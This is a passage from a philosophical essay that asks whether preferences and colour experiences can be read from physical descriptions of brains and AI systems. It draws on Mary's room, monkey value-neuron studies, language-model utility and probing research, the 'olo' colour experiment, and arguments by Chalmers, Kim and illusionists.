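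Jackson eventually agreed that this was too much to believe, and became a physicalist. He still found it natural to think that Mary learns a new fact, but now regarded this as an illusion that the argument should have explained instead of relying on. In his later work, he holds that experiencing red means representing something in the world as being a certain way, and that people mistake what the experience represents for a quality of the experience itself. Mary's experience can represent a tomato as red without anything in her head being red, just as a weather report can be about rain without being wet. On this view, when she leaves her room, she enters a new kind of representational state and gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine that state.

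If Jackson is right, Porter's search for a red thing was a mistake. But the software in a digital camera can also represent a tomato as red, and few people think a camera has experiences. Jackson says that seeing represents the world in an especially rich and immediate way and has a distinctive role in shaping what we believe. Dualists reply that a machine could meet these conditions and still have no experience of red.

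## What has been read from brains and neural networks about value and colour?

Whatever Mary learns when she first sees red, her brain enters a state it was never in before. Neuroscientists can look for such states, and for states that vary with how much an animal wants something. Computer scientists do the same with artificial neural networks. These experiments attempt the backward step, though they start with much less than a complete physical description. Some researchers also go forward, by altering a brain or a network and checking whether its choices, or the colours a person sees, change as predicted.

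### A monkey's exchange rate between juices

In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings of single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes, made while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. They used the choices to work out how much each juice was worth to the animal. Suppose a monkey usually takes one drop of juice A over two drops of juice B, usually takes four drops of B over one of A, and wavers between one drop of A and three of B. One drop of A is then worth three drops of B to the monkey.

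An experimenter can then look for neurons whose firing rates vary with these numbers. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups found in such experiments. Offer value cells respond to the value of one of the juices on offer, chosen juice cells respond to which juice the monkey takes, and chosen value cells respond to the value of whatever it takes. In the example, a chosen value cell would fire at the same rate whether the monkey took one drop of A or three drops of B, although the two differ in taste and volume.

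However, an offer value cell adapts to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can correspond to different values. Suppose the values run from 0 to 5 in one session and the cell's firing rises from 0 to 20 spikes a second. If the values run from 0 to 10 in the next session, the cell still goes from 0 to 20, so each unit of value adds 2 spikes a second instead of 4. A rate of 10 spikes a second then corresponds to a value of 2.5 in the first session and 5 in the second.

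This could mislead the monkey as well as the experimenter. If the values of juice A run up to 10 and those of juice B only up to 5, an offer of A worth 4 produces 8 spikes, and an offer of B worth 3 produces 12. A monkey that took whichever juice produced more spikes would choose B, although A is worth more. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range does not affect the animals' preferences, so the rest of the circuit must correct for it. As with the drinks machines, one cell's firing rate means little without the rest of the system.

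### Switching the cells on and off

A neuron's activity could follow value without affecting the choice, as a speedometer follows a car's speed without turning the wheels. According to an abstract for a talk at Caltech, listed by World Wide (2021), behaviour alone cannot prove that animals choose by computing and comparing values. In 2020, Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues therefore changed monkeys' choices by passing electric current into their orbitofrontal cortex while they were choosing. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* treats such experiments as proof that the values encoded there help to cause choices.

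Experiments that silence the orbitofrontal cortex have given mixed results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off part of the area in mice. The mice's choices became more variable, and the exchange rate between the juices shifted erratically. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed part of the area, along with a region deeper in the brain, for a similar task. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the middle part of the area in rats, and the animals chose as before. The silencing evidently worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task, in which each reward takes more effort than the last. The same group had already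 silenced the outer part without effect.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, conclude that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict many things, including value.

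The experiments differ in species, task and the exact cells the researchers silenced, so they may not contradict one another. Whichever part of the brain is involved, it matters to Porter and Dai's dispute whether a state that varies with value also does what a preference does. If a rat chooses the same way with certain cells switched off, those cells are at most a dispensable part of its preference.

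### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally compute values. They use "value" to mean a number for the worth of a single item, on one scale that covers food, money and time. They accept that a brain can produce such numbers when it has to, but think it usually chooses by other means. For example, someone deciding between an orange and a car will take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to travel. She can make either choice without knowing what each item is worth.

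Many of these other means are rules of thumb. Hayden and Niv discuss one in which the chooser compares the options on a single feature and goes on to the next only if the first doesn't decide between them. For example, a man choosing between two flats might take the one with the lower rent, but if the rents differ by less than £100, take the one with the shorter journey to work.

| | Monthly rent | Journey to work |
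|---|---|---|
| Flat A | £1,000 | 50 minutes |
| Flat B | £1,080 | 35 minutes |
| Flat C | £1,160 | 20 minutes |

He prefers B to A and C to B, because the rents are close and the journeys are shorter. But he prefers A to C, because it saves him £160. He follows a simple rule without error, yet no utility function fits his choices, because they form a cycle.

Hayden and Niv also discuss the problem that led Daniel Bernoulli to introduce the idea of utility in 1738. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, because each possible result adds 50 cents to them (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4 …), but people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli suggested that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm,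 for instance, the game is worth only as much as a certain $2. But according to Hayden and Niv, a utility curve that explains how much people say they would pay has to flatten so quickly that it fails to explain their other choices, and rules of thumb fit their answers better.

Hayden and Niv argue that a neural signal that varies with value may instead reflect attention, vigour or a planned movement, since an animal tends to look longer at a juice it likes and reach for it faster. They propose that animals often learn directly what to do in a given situation, without storing what the result is worth. Such a brain would be more like the drinks machine that stores a table than the one that stores a number for each drink.

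Anyone who explains choices by values can adjust the values to fit any choice. If a monkey that normally prefers apples takes a banana after seeing an orange, perhaps the sight of an orange lowers the value of an apple. Hayden and Niv object that this becomes circular, because values that can shift with every recent event fit any sequence of choices and add nothing to what the events already explain. Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect maximiser has the same fault, since she is rewarded for whatever she does. Different ways of measuring value also disagree, although they should agree if people were consulting a single number. Hayden and Niv take up an older proposal by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that people construct their preferences when someone asks for them.

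All this makes it doubtful that the brain contains a single utility function that could be read. It is less convincing as an objection to the juice experiments. Computing a value would be useful to a monkey that has to weigh changing amounts of two juices on each trial, and the effects of electric current are hard to dismiss as mere correlation. Hayden and Niv mainly warn against assuming that the same thing happens when the monkey, or a person, makes other choices.

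### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial network and run it as often as they like. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find utility functions in language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

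The models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore supposed that the utility of each outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. A computer can search for the means and variances that best fit all the answers.

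Such a utility function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The models also ranked gambles roughly by their expected utility, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires, and larger models did so more closely.

Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to examine the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a network produces when it processes a description. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the researchers adjust the weights until the sums predict the model's choices. In larger models, probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models contain representations of utility, but the probes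 show only that the activations carry information that can be used to predict choices. If a model regularly avoids outcomes in which people die, a probe could predict its choices well by detecting whether a description is about death.

### "No preference" in every comparison

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result arose because the model was forced to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, using both a four-point scale on which it had to lean one way and a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It again favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

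Khan and colleagues infer that the method of questioning largely creates such preferences. This is a good reason to distrust the exchange rate, but the answers have another possible explanation. Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. It may be indifferent, with trivial features of the question deciding its answer when it has to choose, or it may rank the lives and have been trained not to report the ranking. The answers on the two scales fit both accounts, which is the problem of the planner and the reward function again.

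Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a language model's preferences follow a single ranking. They gave seven fairly small models four sets of 50 items each and asked which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If the answers came from one ranking with equal noise on every item, a model that chose A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, the higher of the two rates. On almost every set, almost all the models broke this rule more often than expected by chance, and rewording the question or changing the order of the items did not account for this.

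The rule is not an exact test of what Mazeika and colleagues assumed. They let utilities have different variances, so a single ranking can break the rule if one item has a much larger variance than the others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula gives a 63 per cent chance of choosing A over B, 84 per cent for B over C, and 75 per cent for A over C. But a single ranking can't produce a circle of preferences, and Chawla and colleagues found at least one. A model called GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

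Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. Its answers can then be inconsistent overall, just as a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each member's ranking is consistent. Mixtures of rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking did. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 in one model to almost 5 in another, and was about 2.6 for a set of human answers. However, almost 5 were also needed to account for one model's answers about the size of cities. The size of a city doesn't depend on anyone's values, so some of these "rankings" may be different guesses about the facts. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

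Language models may also be unreliable for inferring people's preferences. Some programs prompt a model to estimate how much a particular person would pay for various things, then fit a utility function to its answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on examples about flights, flats and hotels, and found that no single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. The person may still have a utility function, since the inconsistency is in the model's judgments about her.

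### Do the models act on their utilities?

What people want normally affects how they act, as well as how they answer questions about their wants. Someone who longs to see a hospital built will usually work harder if her work will help to pay for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, so a single ranking can be a very good summary even if it misses some patterns.

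Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each task came in two versions. In both, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's work was judged the best, but the model ranked that outcome high in one version and low in the other. A panel of other language models compared the results without being told which version each came from. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the instructions in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would detect the difference.

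| Difference between the two versions | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" or "a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful, or funds nothing | 40.5% |

Promising a preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the tasks. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it. The models may instead have cared about the outcomes but not believed in the sponsor, since here too different combinations of beliefs and wants can explain the same behaviour. They did, however, respond somewhat to the sponsor when the cause was harmful. Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain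 museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities seem to play part of the role of preferences, because they guide what a model picks but not how well it works.

### A direction that changes choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted utilities to the choices. For each model, they used 4,000 tasks to train a probe that predicts the utilities from the network's internal activity. On 1,000 new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. To test whether the probes merely detected topics, they trained others on the output of a separate program that represents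 what a text is about, and these predicted the utilities less well.

A second test separates liking from content more clearly. The researchers took 500 harmful tasks, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and gave Gemma conversations in which it carried them out. When Gemma was in its normal role as a helpful assistant, the probe's score was 4.52 higher for the harmless tasks. When the instructions told Gemma to play an evil character, the score was 1.15 higher for the harmful ones. The comparison probe's score was higher for the harmless tasks in both roles.

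The experimenters also used the probe's weights as a direction in which to shift Gemma's activations. They shifted the activations one way while the model processed one task and the opposite way while it processed the other. As they varied the shift, the probability that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. This experiment is very close to changing the number in the drinks machine's tea cell, and it is better evidence than any correlation for a state that functions as a preference.

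It is less clear whose preference the direction represents. The same direction steered Gemma's choices in each of six other roles, including the evil character, whose ranking of tasks was slightly opposed to the assistant's. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single set of preferences behind all the roles. Anyone looking for a single utility function for Gemma would face Dai's problem with the master and the slave, even though they could read and alter every number in the network. The probe also distinguishes true statements from false ones, so the direction may represent something broader than preference, such as what is fitting to say or do in the role.

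### A colour that no natural light produces

The nearest thing to a forward step for colour is an experiment by Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), reported in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*. Medium-wave cones respond to a band of wavelengths that lies entirely within the bands of the other two kinds, so any natural light that excites them also excites some cones of the other kinds. The researchers avoided this by targeting single cells. They mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each subject's eye and identified their types, then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and delivered about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second to the cones they had chosen. The subject saw a small square slightly to one side of where she was looking.

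The researchers' theory predicted that aiming laser light only at medium-wave cones would produce a colour outside the range of normal vision, which they called "olo". Five subjects made 222 colour matches, adjusting one patch of light until it looked the same as the laser square. They had to add white to olo before it matched the purest natural blue-green.

Such a match lets the experimenters calculate where olo lies. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the natural light produces responses of 3, 6 and 1 in the long-, medium- and short-wave cones, and that the added white contributes 1 to each. Olo alone must then produce 2, 5 and 0. The medium-wave cones' share of the total response is 60 per cent (6 out of 10) for the natural light and 71 per cent (5 out of 7) for olo.

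When the researchers shifted each pulse by two cones as a control, the square took on the laser's ordinary colour. Subjects also had to say how a red line was tilted on an olo background. They did this reliably with accurate pulses, but could only guess when the pulses were shifted. Only about a third of the light that the cones absorbed went to the intended cell, so nobody has yet seen pure olo. Three of the five subjects were among the paper's authors, though they didn't know which condition they were in.

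The researchers predicted from theory that olo would be more saturated than any natural blue-green. They then asked the subjects how it looked. The subjects called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", and all rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the natural light. Even the matches, which seem like purely physical measurements, depend on a person judging that two patches look alike.

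One cell's activity would not be enough to predict a colour. *It's not easy seeing green* describes earlier experiments in which people looked at spots of light about as small as a single cone, against a dark background. Spots of the same wavelength appeared in very different hues. *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* explains that a single cone's response depends on both wavelength and brightness, so the brain has to compare the responses of different types of cone.

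### Monkeys, strangers and unlabelled maps

In 2009, researchers used gene therapy to add a third type of cone to the eyes of adult colour-blind squirrel monkeys. The monkeys began to tell apart colours they had confused before. Fong and colleagues point out that the study could not show what the new colours were like for the monkeys. They hope to use their lasers to imitate the treatment in colour-blind people, who could describe what they saw.

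The labels for one person's brain activity can also come from other people. In 2025, the neuroscientists Bannert and Bartels predicted which colour a person was seeing from that person's brain activity, using brain data collected from other people. If this works, the activity that goes with a colour must have something in common across brains. But the researchers could label a prediction "red" only because they knew which colour the other people had been looking at.

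Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2025) compared people's experience of colour without using colour labels. They used judgments of how similar pairs of colours look, and searched for the matching between two sets of colours that best preserved those similarities. As a simplified example, suppose Ann rates the difference between red and orange as 2, between orange and yellow as 3, and between red and yellow as 5. Ben rates three colours that we know only as X, Y and Z. He rates the difference between X and Y as 5, between Y and Z as 3, and between X and Z as 2. The only matching that fits pairs X with Ann's red, Y with her yellow and Z with her orange. This method doesn't require anyone to say which of Ben's colours is red, but it still depends on his judgments of how alike they look.

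### What the experimenter has to supply

No experimenter found a value or a colour by looking at neurons or activations alone. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad needed the monkeys' choices to recognise a value cell, and the colour researchers needed reports, matches or similarity judgments. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, an article about the juice experiments and their successors, defines value in its glossary as something that an agent's actions have to reveal.

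A small example shows why this criterion matters. Suppose a probe gives two activations weights of 2 and −1. A task with activations of 3 and 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and a task with activations of 1 and 2 scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The model chooses the first task, so we take the score as a measure of how much it likes a task. Weights of −2 and 1 would give scores of −5 and 0. This second probe predicts the choices equally well if we suppose that its score measures liking and that the model always picks the task it likes least. Changing the activations can't show which probe is right, because any change that raises one probe's score lowers the other's. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, the probe has a negated version that only the meaning of "liking" rules out.

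A decoder can do more than reproduce the choices used to build it. Suppose the activity of a monkey's cells closely matches its choices in a thousand trials, and then in one trial the activity strongly indicates juice A while the monkey presses the button for B. The experimenter could reasonably call this a slip. She would be interpreting that trial by the scheme that works for the others, as Lewis does with a defective calculator.

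This doesn't work for a mistake that affects all the choices. If a neuroscientist scans the brain of the woman at the chocolate auction and trains a decoder on her bids, the decoder will give a higher value after the auctioneer mentions a high number, whether the number biases her or she enjoys naming a price close to it. Training the decoder only on bids made when nobody had mentioned a number would give a lower value, but the neuroscientist would already have assumed that those bids show what the chocolate is worth to the woman.

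## Does the reply work for colour as it does for preferences?

When Wei Dai read *Consciousness*, he recognised the form of its argument. Porter had already told him that a purely physical description of a mind contains no utility function, and was now saying that it contains no colour. Dai had answered the first argument by going from a utility function to a machine and back again. In a comment on *Consciousness*, he granted that this answer fails for colour. We don't know how to go from a colour to a physical description of a mind that can experience it, and we can't tell from a physical description which colours a mind is experiencing or could experience.

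The thread contains two versions of this comment. One says that we cannot tell "even in principle". The other omits those words, and in it Dai adds that he isn't sure this will always be the case. If we cannot tell only because we don't yet know enough, neuroscientists may one day fill the gap, and the reply will then work for colour as it does for preferences. If we cannot tell even in principle, Porter's argument about colour succeeds, whereas his argument about preferences is at best half right.

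### Copying a visual system

Anyone could describe one forward step for colour, which is to record the position of every particle in the body of a woman looking at a clear sky and use the record to specify a copy. Most people in the discussion would have expected the copy to experience blue. One commenter wrote that a brain physically indistinguishable from a normal one will always be conscious, and that anyone can test this by having a child. Porter had no reason to disagree about an exact copy, because he thought experiences were part of the brain. He also allowed that a chip could be conscious if it were the right kind of quantum computer. He rejected only the idea that an ordinary computer simulating the woman would see blue because it produced the same statements about the sky as she does.

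But in Dai's reply about preferences, the engineer starts with a utility function and works out the wiring, without copying anything. She could build a machine that likes its tea at exactly 61 degrees, even if nobody has ever had that preference, because the function specifies what the machine has to do. Someone who copies a brain needs an original and must already know that the original sees blue. They can learn this only by asking the woman or by assuming that the sky looks to her as it looks to other people. Either way, they have taken the backward step by another route before they start copying.

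A colour that nobody has seen makes the contrast clearer. Suppose a client asks for a mind that sees the extra colour that Jackson's Fred sees. The engineer could add a fourth kind of cone and connect it so that the mind sorts tomatoes that look alike to us into two groups. She would have good reason to expect a new colour. But if the client said he had wanted a *different* new colour, she would have no idea what to change.

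Colouring the parts would not help either. One commenter on *Consciousness* asked whether we would understand anything better if the part of the brain that deals with red turned out to be red. We would then have to wonder why the part that deals with the smell of sewage doesn't smell of sewage.

Another reader thought that nobody could in practice design our experience of red from scratch, even if Dennett is right that the experience is a complex of reactions which evolved together with things like the colours of ripe fruit. Evolution made this complex so irregular that a designer would be very unlikely to come up with it. But this is a practical difficulty, and Dai's search through all possible machines was also impractical.

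The reader who defended Gary Drescher's comparison between colours and generated symbols came closest to proposing a real derivation. He could not carry it out, but he said what it would involve. We would describe how a cognitive system works, what distinctions it has to make, and what constraints it works under, such as keeping colours independent of sounds. We would then find out which parts of the system can get information from which others. Only certain ways of representing the information, perhaps only one, would satisfy all these conditions. We would have the answer when we could say "Aha!" and see that information received under those constraints must have just the qualities that colours have.

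If someone did this, she could derive blue from the constraints, and the asymmetry between colours and preferences would disappear. The method could plausibly explain why colours vary in three dimensions, or why nothing looks both reddish and greenish. It is harder to imagine it explaining why the sky looks the way it does to us rather than some other way that fits the same constraints.

### Must someone say which state is pain?

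Dai's second point concerned the backward step. Experimenters can already guess what colour a person is seeing from her brain activity, but only by using labels that came from somebody's reports or from the colours on a screen. In a later post, *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, Porter imagines an artificial scientist that has no such labels but is good at finding the simplest system of causes behind its data. It might discover that people's brains are sometimes in a state X, that Y causes X, and that Z causes Y. Its model could be entirely correct, but someone would have to tell it that X is pain. Porter adds that even then it would not know what being in X is like, unless it could feel pain itself.

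Porter also wrote that a purely physical description doesn't contain experiences and makes no reference to them. A commenter pointed out that the lack of reference doesn't show that the experiences are missing. A list of the thousand brightest objects in the night sky can include the Evening Star without mentioning it by that name, because the Evening Star is Venus and Venus is on the list. Porter replied that he had been outlining an argument rather than making it.

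The commenter is right that a missing word proves nothing, as with the table and the river. But an astronomer can find the Evening Star on the list because she knows that the name means the bright object that appears in the west after sunset, and she can work out from the planets' orbits which object that is. Similarly, if "pain" means the state that results from injury and makes people wince, Porter's artificial scientist can find it without being told, and so can take the backward step. If "pain" means a state with a certain feel, the scientist has nothing to search for in its model and cannot take the step.

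Chalmers thinks we mean the feel, but he suggests another way to get from brains to experiences. He argues that, by a law of nature, two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Suppose this were false, and a silicon duplicate of your visual system produced blue where your own produces red. Surgeons could install the duplicate beside the original, with a switch between them. As they flipped the switch back and forth, the tomato in front of you would look red, then blue, then red again. But the duplicate does everything the original does, so you would still say and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the colour would stay the same.

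If he is right, scientists could compile a catalogue that pairs each functional organisation with the experience people report, and use it to infer either one from the other. That would be the kind of progress Dai hoped for in one version of the comment. But the catalogue would not explain why the two go together, and it would have no entry for a bat, which cannot report its experience. We can find the utility function of a well-made drinks machine without such a catalogue.

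### Why an engineer can build a want

Chalmers tests whether a mental word stands for what a state does or for how it feels by asking whether something could be an example of it without having any particular feel. A system that adapts its behaviour to new circumstances has learned, whatever it feels, so "learning" stands for what a state does, while "sensation" stands for how a state feels. Desire is less clear, because wanting something often involves what he calls a felt "tug", but he thinks there is a strong case for defining it by what it does. He points out that Freud's readers could make sense of unconscious desires. Since nobody feels an unconscious tug, they must have been thinking of a desire as a state that brings about a certain sort of behaviour.

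He also thinks we can at least arguably imagine someone whose states do exactly what ours do, but who has different experiences. But he thinks we cannot imagine someone who matches us in what her states do, how they feel and how they are related to her surroundings, yet believes or wants something different. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because only the second case holds feelings fixed. It shows that wants are nothing over and above function, feeling and surroundings, but not that function alone is enough.

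The philosopher Jaegwon Kim makes nearly the same distinction in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, arguing that beliefs and desires are reducible to the physical but the felt qualities of experience are not. To reduce a mental state, in his sense, we first define it by its causal role and then find the physical state that plays this role. An engineer could also use such a definition to start building a desire for tea, as "a state that makes the machine reach for whichever cup it believes to hold tea", but she could not work out how to wire a machine to experience blue from the definition "a state with a bluish feel".

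Kim makes an exception for the similarities and differences between felt qualities, which he holds show up in behaviour and so are reducible in principle. A driver needs to notice when a traffic light changes colour, and the engineer can build a machine that detects the change. She can also build one that classes orange as closer to red than to green. Kim thinks these relations are what matter in our thinking. But he cannot reduce the individual qualities themselves, so he says that physicalism is not the whole truth but is near enough.

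A review also called *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* objects that Kim goes too quickly from "qualia are not functionalizable" to the conclusion that physicalism is false of them, because qualia might be related to the physical facts in some weaker way that a physicalist could accept. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help Dai. If blue is a physical state that nobody could recognise as blue from its description, the physicalist is right about what exists, but the backward step still fails.

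### How many molecules make a flash of red?

Porter's later post gives another reason for treating colour differently, although he doesn't apply it to preferences. Suppose that a flash of red in someone's visual field depends on a brain process involving a certain kind of molecule. With no molecules or only one, there is no flash, and with 1,000 there definitely is. Now imagine 1,000 people, the first with one molecule taking part in the process, the second with two, and so on. Do the people with 234 or 569 see a flash?

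Porter complains that functionalists usually say there is no definite threshold. He accepts this for a transistor, which may count as storing a 1 when it holds 1,000 electrons and a 0 when it holds none. We care only about how the transistor behaves, and its designers make sure it hardly ever holds an intermediate number such as 569. But he thinks a person either experiences a flash of red or does not, and that it is absurd to say "there is no exact fact" about someone's experience.

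A commenter answered that experiences come in degrees, so the strength of the flash could be any number between 0 and 1. Porter replied that this does not remove the problem, because even a faint flash has an exact strength, and the physical facts would still have to determine that strength for every possible arrangement of molecules.

Preferences don't have to meet this standard. If a woman's liking for tea depended on the number of molecules in the same way, we could say that at 569 there was no fact about whether she preferred tea or was indifferent. People already have gaps in their rankings, as with the pyramids and the giant panda, and nobody thinks this makes their other preferences unreal. So a rule for the backward step could give a vague answer about what a person wants and still be correct, whereas on Porter's view a vague answer about what they experience is always incomplete.

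It is doubtful, however, that experience is always so definite. One reader of *Consciousness* couldn't tell his blue mug from his purple one when he saw them from the corner of his eye. When he turned to look at one that had seemed blue, it looked both colours for a moment, as best he could describe it, and then just purple. Porter could say that the reader had a definite experience and described it badly, but he would then be assuming the principle he is trying to establish.

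Porter seems to have ended up pressing the argument about colour harder than the one about preferences. *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* describes a plan that he attributes to the Singularity Institute, which worked on AI safety. Its researchers would study human genomes, brains and behaviour until they understood the procedure by which people make choices, and would then improve this procedure by its own standards. That would be a backward step from physical facts to values on a very large scale. Porter's two main reservations are that the institute has the wrong theory of what exists, because the theory omits experience, and that it hopes to hand philosophical problems over to simulated researchers. He does not retract his claim that a physical description contains no preferences, but his failure to repeat it here suggests that he had come to regard colour as the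 harder case.

### Defining an experience by what it does

Functionalists think that Dai conceded too much. When David Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed defining mental states by their causes and effects, they meant to include sensations. A reader of *Consciousness* gave a rough version of such a definition for red. He supposed that his memory held 10,000 vividly red things, all connected under the label "red". An engineer could build such a network, and the reader asked why the experience of red couldn't just be the stimulation of the whole network at once.

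Not every definition works, though. Some colour-blind people also have synaesthesia, a condition in which things like letters or sounds make a person see colours. According to a commenter in the same thread, these people can experience colours that their eyes don't register. If "an experience of red" meant the state that red light produces in someone, a person whose eyes don't register red could never have one. Functionalists can avoid this problem if they define the experience by its place among the other colours and the reactions it sets off, without mentioning light.

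Chalmers has a more general objection. We learn the phrase "green sensation" when somebody tells us that it is the sort we have when we look at grass and trees. But the phrase means the kind of *experience* that usually occurs when grass causes a state in us, not "whatever state grass causes". We still have not defined "experience". He compares this to describing the icon on a Rolls-Royce as the kind of icon that Rolls-Royce cars have, which doesn't make the icon a car. Functionalists will answer that "experience" has a functional definition too, so the comparison illustrates the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

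Illusionists, such as the philosopher Keith Frankish, agree that no functional state has the qualities Chalmers has in mind, but they think nothing else has them either. In their view, we believe in these qualities because our brains represent their own states as having them. If illusionists are right, an engineer who wants to build the experience of blue has to build a system that sorts light, remembers it, reacts to it, and is convinced that there is something indescribable about how the sky looks.

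That seems possible in principle, and Porter did not deny it. One commenter listed things that a universe run by a computer might contain, and asked him which of them he would not expect to find there. The list ran from life to life that perceives threats, life that communicates, life that remembers, life with a grammar that lets it say "I saw a red thing", and finally life that asks what is red about red. Porter answered that a computer could mimic all of it. For an illusionist, the engineer's work is then finished, and Dai's reply applies to colour as well as it does to preferences.

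Chalmers says he has little idea what it could mean to call consciousness an illusion, since he is surer of consciousness than of anything else. An illusionist can at least explain why he would say that, because her theory predicts that people will be sure they are conscious. But illusionism restores the symmetry between colours and preferences only for people who can accept that nothing looks blue to anyone in the sense they had supposed. Many readers will find it easier to believe that colours and preferences differ.

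### Can anything want without feeling?

Philosophers who think that wanting involves more than a functional state can also challenge the asymmetry from the other side. Some connect desire with pleasure. On one version of this view, to want tea is to be disposed to feel pleased when one seems to be getting it and displeased when one does not.

Galen Strawson supported a link between desire and feeling with an imaginary race called the Weather Watchers. They cannot move and have no tendency to act, but they hope for sunshine and are glad when it comes. It seems natural to say that they want it. If so, an engineer who defines a want by the actions it produces has defined the wrong thing, and her drinks machine may have no preferences.

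A functionalist can widen the definition of desire to include effects on thought and feeling. A Weather Watcher's desire for sunshine makes him think about the clouds, notice when they part and feel relieved. Strawson's example shows that wanting need not lead to movement, but it shows that wanting needs a *feel* only if relief and pleasure cannot themselves be functional states.

If pleasure and pain can't be read off a physical description, it should be possible for a woman's pleasure and pain to be swapped, as philosophers imagine colours being swapped. When she drinks tea, she has the feeling we have when we burn a hand, but she smiles, asks for another cup and remembers the afternoon fondly. This is much harder to accept than the idea that her red is our green. Many people would say that a feeling she welcomes, seeks out and wants to continue is not pain. If they are right, pleasure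 is partly defined by what it does, and a theory that bases desire on pleasure would tie wants more closely to function than it first appears to.

Consciousness might also be needed to give our thoughts their subject matter. Chalmers reports Searle's view that the content of a belief depends on a conscious state, or on one that the belief can bring about. On this view, without consciousness there are only states that behave *as if* they were about something. The philosopher Adam Pautz combines a similar idea with Lewis's theory of interpretation. On his account, experiences come first, and a person's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best sense of him given his experiences. To interpret Karl, we would therefore need to know how things look and feel to him. If we could not read his experiences off the physical facts, we could not read off his wants either.

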